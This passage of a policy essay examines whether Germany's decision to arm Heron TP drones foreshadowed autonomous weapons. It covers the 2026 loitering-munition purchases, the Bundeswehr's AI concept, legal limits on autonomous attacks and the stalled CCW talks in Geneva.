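Kreowski asked in his article whether armed drones would tempt governments into more and riskier missions. Franke answered "perhaps", but thought it unlikely that a cautious Bundestag would send more missions abroad because of a handful of Heron TPs, which cannot hold territory and whose crews would have to deploy with them. She and Scheidt cited research finding that drones make some operations, such as strikes on terrorists, easier and so potentially more likely, while their effect on wars between states is unclear. Marxsen trusted the parliamentary check less, because the majority that votes on a mission also supports the government. He also expected soldiers to use explosive weapons more often once they no longer had to wait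 for a jet.

Germany has no record of armed drone missions that could test either forecast. Asked whether a future government might loosen the rules, the ministry replied that all past governments had acted lawfully and that there was no reason to doubt future ones. If Marxsen's reading of the law is right, his example of Syria is a reason to doubt them. FIfF's related fear that armed drones would provoke enemies into attacking has even less support, and the open letter offers no evidence for it.

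Kreowski complained that the hearing had brought hardly anything on such questions, although Marxsen's statement discussed both the lower threshold for missions and the strain on residents. But the statement seems to have changed few minds on the committee. According to Pletsch, the SPD's defence specialists signalled their approval of arming after the hearing, while the party's branches in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg came out against it.

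### Cost, air defence and the war in Ukraine

FIfF's last practical objection was that armed drones are extremely expensive and of very limited use. Bayer and Meißner expect savings because a drone burns less fuel than a manned aircraft, stays up longer and puts no pilot at risk. They conclude that Germany should forgo armed drones only if the ethical drawbacks outweigh the economic savings, but they don't quantify either. Franke and Scheidt say it is disputed whether drones are cheaper, since that depends on the mission.

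FIfF predicted that armed drones would not help defend Germany because they would probably not be allowed to fly in European airspace, and that elsewhere they could operate only where there was no working air defence. The first prediction was reasonable in 2020, when the ministry described access to German airspace as a long-term goal. It has since proved wrong, as the Heron TP now flies in German airspace, though without weapons.

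The second objection has held up much better, and supporters never really contested it. Franke and Scheidt listed vulnerability to air defence among the limits of drones in 2020. That autumn, Azerbaijan used drones to great effect against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, which briefly suggested that FIfF had been too absolute. Franke's verdict was "yes and no", because defending against drones is difficult and depends on the type of drone. Ukraine's Turkish-built Bayraktar TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but Ukraine largely stopped sending them over the front after Russia had organised its air defences. The Heron TP, which has more than twice the TB2's wingspan, could still watch Russian forces from a safe distance, but it would be a poor choice for firing missiles at troops on the front line.

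The war has had the opposite effect for armed drones in general. Both armies rely on small, cheap attack drones and loitering munitions, and few people would now say that such weapons are useless for defending a country. FIfF's sentence about national defence referred to large drones like the Heron TP, and it remains largely right about them, but it no longer works as an argument against the munitions that the Bundeswehr is now buying.

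The original case for arming the Heron TP has also weakened, because the missions it was based on have ended. The Bundeswehr left Afghanistan in 2021 and Mali in 2023. If it joins a similar mission, the argument that armed drones protect soldiers will become relevant again.

FIfF had also warned that armed drones would drive the arms race. Franke replied in 2021 that more than 20 states already had them, that few had bought them because an enemy had them, and that a German refusal would not stop other states. Franke still seems right about the effect of a German refusal, but the claim about why states buy armed drones is less convincing now that Russia and Ukraine each build drones to outdo the other and Germany cites Russia as a reason to arm its own.

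## Whether armed drones lead to autonomous weapons

Most of FIfF's objections concerned armed drones as they were in 2020, but its argument that they were a precursor to autonomous drones was a forecast. By late 2026 Germany had bought AI-supported loitering munitions and written rules for military AI, so it is possible to assess that forecast.

### The argument and its critics

The argument makes several separate claims, one of which is technical. In the open letter in FIfF-Kommunikation, Kreowski wrote that programs already search for targets and that in autonomous drones they would also fire the weapon. The AI researchers whose appeal FIfF reprinted in 2021 went further, claiming that a software update would be enough to make any modern armed drone autonomous.

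The 2018 coalition agreement had rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and promised to seek a worldwide ban. Kreowski asked what this promise would be worth once people began to say that soldiers needed these weapons for their protection.

In their appeal in FIfF-Kommunikation, the researchers also argued that if a government decides not to arm drones, other states can check that it keeps to this. But they said outsiders cannot see weapons becoming more autonomous, which happens gradually as the algorithms grow more complex. They gave the example of Libya, where the UN had reported a probable fully autonomous drone attack but could not confirm it. They concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons must cover armed drones too.

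Kreowski also gave FIfF's professional judgement that it seemed impossible to develop programs that could make life-and-death decisions in line with international law. This is consistent with the technical claim, because it may be easy to build a drone that fires by itself but very hard to build one that does so lawfully. FIfF worried about this combination.

Bayer and Meißner had rejected the objection a few months earlier, arguing that a person decides on every drone strike, that air and ship defence systems are automatic too, and that planners, developers and operators can limit what a drone does by itself. On this view, adopting remote-controlled drones is a separate decision from adopting autonomous weapons, which Germany had already decided against. The reply is correct about 2020, but it does not address FIfF's doubt that planners would keep wanting to limit automation.

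Dahlmann took a position between the two. She thought arming the five Heron TPs was fairly unproblematic in itself, since it carried little more risk than arming other systems, but that it could be a first step towards autonomous weapons. She expected engineers to move functions one by one from the ground station to the aircraft. Each move would let the drone react faster and depend less on a radio link that an enemy could disrupt. She did not think the next German drone or the one after it would be fully autonomous, but she expected many grey areas along the way. Her argument is more useful than FIfF's because it explains why armed forces that reject autonomous weapons might still move towards them.

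### Who does what in an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, often called the kill chain. In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) lists them as finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack, engaging it and assessing the result.

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands at the edge of a wood, within range of German troops. The table shows who would carry out each step in four kinds of attack. The Heron TP column follows the Defence Ministry's plans of 2020. The two columns on loitering munitions are based on Wiegold's account of the Bundeswehr's new munitions in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (2026) and, where that account has gaps, on how such weapons generally work.

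| Step | Heron TP strike | Loitering munition with an operator | Same munition, link lost after approval | Fully autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, using the drone's sensors | Software, with the operator watching | Software, with the operator watching | Software |
| Fix | Crew | Software; operator confirms | Software; operator confirms | Software |
| Track | Crew, helped by software | Software, with the operator watching | Software alone once the link fails | Software |
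| Select | An officer authorises the attack | Operator approves the target | Operator, before the link fails | Software |
| Engage | Crew fires and can break off | Software steers; operator can step in | Software; nobody can step in | Software |
| Assess | Crew, with the drone still overhead | Troops or another drone | Troops or another drone | Software, or nobody |

An operator who approves the target still makes the final decision, but people do less of the work leading up to it. The Heron TP's crew would find the launcher, report it and wait for an order. The munition's software does much of this itself, and the operator confirms or approves its steps. An operator with only a few seconds to decide may have little information beyond the picture the software provides.

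The effect of losing the radio link depends on when it fails. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has approved the launcher as a target, the software completes an attack that a person chose, but nobody can stop it if civilians come out of the wood in the last few seconds. If the link fails before the operator has approved a target, the munition needs an instruction for that case. According to the Bundestag's research service, as quoted by Wiegold, a partly autonomous weapon that loses contact usually crashes or destroys itself, depending on its programming. A munition programmed to pick a launcher and attack it anyway would be carrying out a fully autonomous attack.

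The technical claim therefore fits a loitering munition better than the drone FIfF was writing about. A munition that can already recognise a launcher and steer itself into it needs little more than a changed instruction to become autonomous. To make the Heron TP autonomous, engineers would have had to automate far more than the firing. FIfF's letter does not describe how the Heron TP searches for targets, and the researchers offered no evidence that their claim was true of every modern armed drone.

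### The purchases of 2026 and the software update

In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €540 million for loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. By late November the Bundeswehr was testing their tactical use. On 22 November soldiers prepared one of Helsing's HX-2 munitions for launch during an exercise of the German armoured brigade in Lithuania.

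Between the purchase and these trials, the ministry adopted rules for AI throughout the armed forces and their administration. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundeswehr's AI concept, contains these rules and took effect on 9 April. It requires the Bundeswehr to be able to update AI systems during a mission. Staff are to retrain a system on new data, validate the new version and load it onto equipment already in use, and they can add new capabilities in the same way. The ministry wants weapons in particular to change fairly often, to keep up with technology and battlefield conditions.

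The researchers' "software update" has thus become a planned routine, but the ministry requires checks. Specialists who did not help to develop the system must validate each retrained version. After any substantial change, the system needs a new assessment of whether it complies with the law, ethical standards and NATO's principles for military AI. An update that removed the operator's approval would surely count as substantial. These checks make an accidental or unnoticed change less likely, but they would not stop the ministry from making the change deliberately.

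### Protecting soldiers as a reason for autonomy

In 2020 the government told the Left Party that a person must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such", including its limits and conditions. It added that the decision to use lethal force must remain with people. Eckert compares this with the AI concept, in which the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. People are to take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. The ministry says less interaction may be needed in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

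Eckert rightly concludes that the government now takes a broader view of human control, though the 2020 wording already left some room for this. Under it, a person who decides on the use of a weapon "as such" and sets its limits need not approve every shot. By 2022 the government was also saying openly that it wanted weapons with autonomous functions. The AI concept goes further by stating explicitly that a weapon can attack without anyone taking part at that moment and still count as under human control.

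The ministry gave Correctiv two examples of what this might allow. In one, a ship's defences fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves after a person has activated them. This is close to the automatic ship defences that Bayer and Meißner had mentioned, and few people would object to it. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue soldiers who have been cut off.

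The second example is very close to what Kreowski predicted. Enemy positions usually have people in them, and automatic fire on them is meant to protect soldiers. A ministry spokeswoman insisted that the decision to use military force remains with people, and somebody would presumably have to order the rescue. But she did not say which steps of an attack a person must carry out.

The AI concept supports Kreowski's suspicion in other ways. The BMVg calls more AI indispensable, partly to protect its own personnel. It also wants ethical assessments to consider that people's moral preferences change during crises and conflicts. The public may also have to choose between protecting soldiers and keeping human control, which Masuhr and Schaal (2026) treat as being in tension in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, a study of public acceptance of military AI.

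The government has not formally broken its promise. In its reply to questions from AfD members, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it again rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and said it was seeking a ban. The Bundeswehr (2026) likewise tells the public that people will keep making the important decisions.

Kreowski was right to ask what the promise was worth, because it rules out very little. In a footnote to the AI concept, the ministry defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one meant primarily to use lethal force only against people. The weapon must also perceive, judge, decide and learn without any human influence or control. A munition that seeks out tanks falls outside this definition even if nobody chooses the tank. So does one that selects people by itself within an area an officer has marked on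 a map. Hardly any armed force would want a weapon that met every part of the definition, so Germany gives up very little by rejecting it.

### Whether a program can apply the law of war

On 6 November 2026 the Bundestag's research service completed a study of human control over autonomous weapons. Wiegold, who quotes from it at length, points out that press reports wrongly presented it as a warning about the Bundeswehr's loitering munitions. The researchers found that autonomous functions are not illegal in themselves, and that the law does not specify which decisions a person must take part in. The law requires an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion and follow proper precautions, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

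The researchers partly agree with FIfF. They write that autonomous weapons reach their limits when an attack calls for complex legal judgements on the spot. But people can make some of those judgements in advance. For a weapon that has lost its link, the study lists conditions that others have proposed:

- The weapon may attack only a specific target that people have already identified, not anything that fits a general profile.
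- It may act alone only within a very small area and for a very short time.
- When the time runs out or it leaves the area, it must switch itself off or return to base.
- Its behaviour must remain predictable even if a sensor fails.

People must also be able to predict with enough certainty what will happen in the area during the attack. Under these conditions the program does not have to apply the law, because an officer has already applied it to a situation that is unlikely to change. This could work for the launcher in the example, if the wood is empty and the munition needs only a minute to reach it, but not for a munition that circles over a road for hours and attacks anything that looks like a launcher.

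FIfF's judgement is therefore too sweeping for the first case and much more convincing for the second. Kreowski did describe decisions made in advance, but he saw them as part of the problem because they move the choice between life and death to the time of programming. He gave no reason for his judgement beyond FIfF's expertise. AI has advanced enormously since 2020, so the limits of programs at that time are no longer a good enough reason. A better reason is that the law requires commanders to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for doing so that a programmer could copy.

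Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, concludes from the study that the new munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. He said this to Wiegold, with whom he makes a podcast. His conclusion is fair for an attack in which the operator has approved the target. But correct use depends partly on what the software does when the link fails too early, and the public cannot check that.

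### What outsiders can check, and the talks in Geneva

The researchers' claim about verification has held up well. An inspector can see a missile under a wing but cannot tell by looking whether a munition waits for approval. BMVg requires tamper-proof records of what its AI systems do and how they change, which should help its own auditors, but other states have no access to them. The AfD members had also asked how Germany would stop software updates abroad from converting German drone software to fully autonomous warfare. The Bundesregierung replied only that it decides on export licences case by case. That gives it some control over the sale, but it did not explain how it would detect a later update.

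This does not mean that a ban must include all armed drones. Software could also make a remotely controlled boat or ground vehicle autonomous, so by the same reasoning, the ban would have to cover those too. Few states that use armed drones would give them up to prevent weapons they might build later.

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Kreowski complained in 2020 that 30 states there supported a ban and that Germany, despite its coalition agreement, was not one of them. Germany has since worked with France on a proposal to commit all CCW members to a list of safeguards. People would have to understand the weapon, set its mission, target types, time and area, and take responsibility for its use. The list does not require a person to approve each target. Eckert reports that Germany also argued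 in Geneva that a person need not have permanent, direct control.

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether negotiations on binding rules would begin. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico but not Germany, had proposed starting these negotiations. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

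Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and that by 3:30 a.m. the text had also lost a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives the same outcome and also describes Russia as the main obstacle.

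Germany was not to blame for the failure, but there is still no international ban, and the limits on Germany's own weapons are largely those its ministry writes. The head of the ministry's innovation and cyber department approved the AI concept. In 2020 Dahlmann had noted that the Bundestag had never passed a resolution on autonomous weapons, and she recommended that it set guidelines for the ministry. The Bundesregierung says that parliament influences the rules of engagement because it must mandate each armed mission. This gives the Bundestag real power, but it exercises that power one mission at a time, after the weapons have been designed and bought.

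### Whether the Heron TP led there

The order of events fits the forecast. The Bundestag approved missiles for the Heron TP in 2022 and AI-supported munitions in 2026. There is much less evidence that the first decision led to the second. Different companies build the two weapons, and no German Heron TP is known to have flown armed, so the Bundeswehr is unlikely to have learned from using it that way. Autonomous weapons also do not have to come after remotely controlled ones. The much older Harpy was built to attack enemy radar without an operator choosing the target.

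The war in Ukraine better explains Germany's interest in autonomous weapons. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, a study for the Bundeswehr think tank GIDS, Werner (2026) writes that the war focused attention on new military technologies, and he lists loitering munitions among the Bundeswehr's first purchases in this field. The government says it needs such munitions for defence and deterrence, and the defence ministry warns in its AI concept that enemies may let machines make decisions about attacks. These reasons would apply even if Germany had not armed the Heron TP.

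Any army facing jammers also has a reason to let software finish an attack, because a munition that needs its radio link until the last second is useless if the enemy can cut the link. An army that launches cheap munitions by the hundred will also be short of people to watch each one, whereas a Heron TP has a crew, an officer and a legal adviser behind it. The BMVg names making up for limited personnel as another reason for using more AI.

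Dahlmann foresaw that jamming would add to the pressure towards autonomy, and the grey areas she expected now appear in what a munition does when its link fails. She thought the move to autonomy would come through the Eurodrone and the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a fighter jet with accompanying drones, but it came first in small munitions.

The Heron TP decision may still have had a political effect, because a party that had accepted missiles on a large drone in 2022 would have found it harder to refuse a small drone with a warhead inside later. The AfD members called the purchase of loitering munitions remarkable, given how long earlier coalitions had struggled over armed drones. But Russia's invasion came before both decisions and largely explains them. If the Bundestag had refused the Heron TP's missiles in 2022, it would probably have bought the munitions in 2026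 anyway.

The same members asked the federal government what it had learned about AI from the years of debate over arming drones. It answered that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons and that the Bundeswehr always follows the law.
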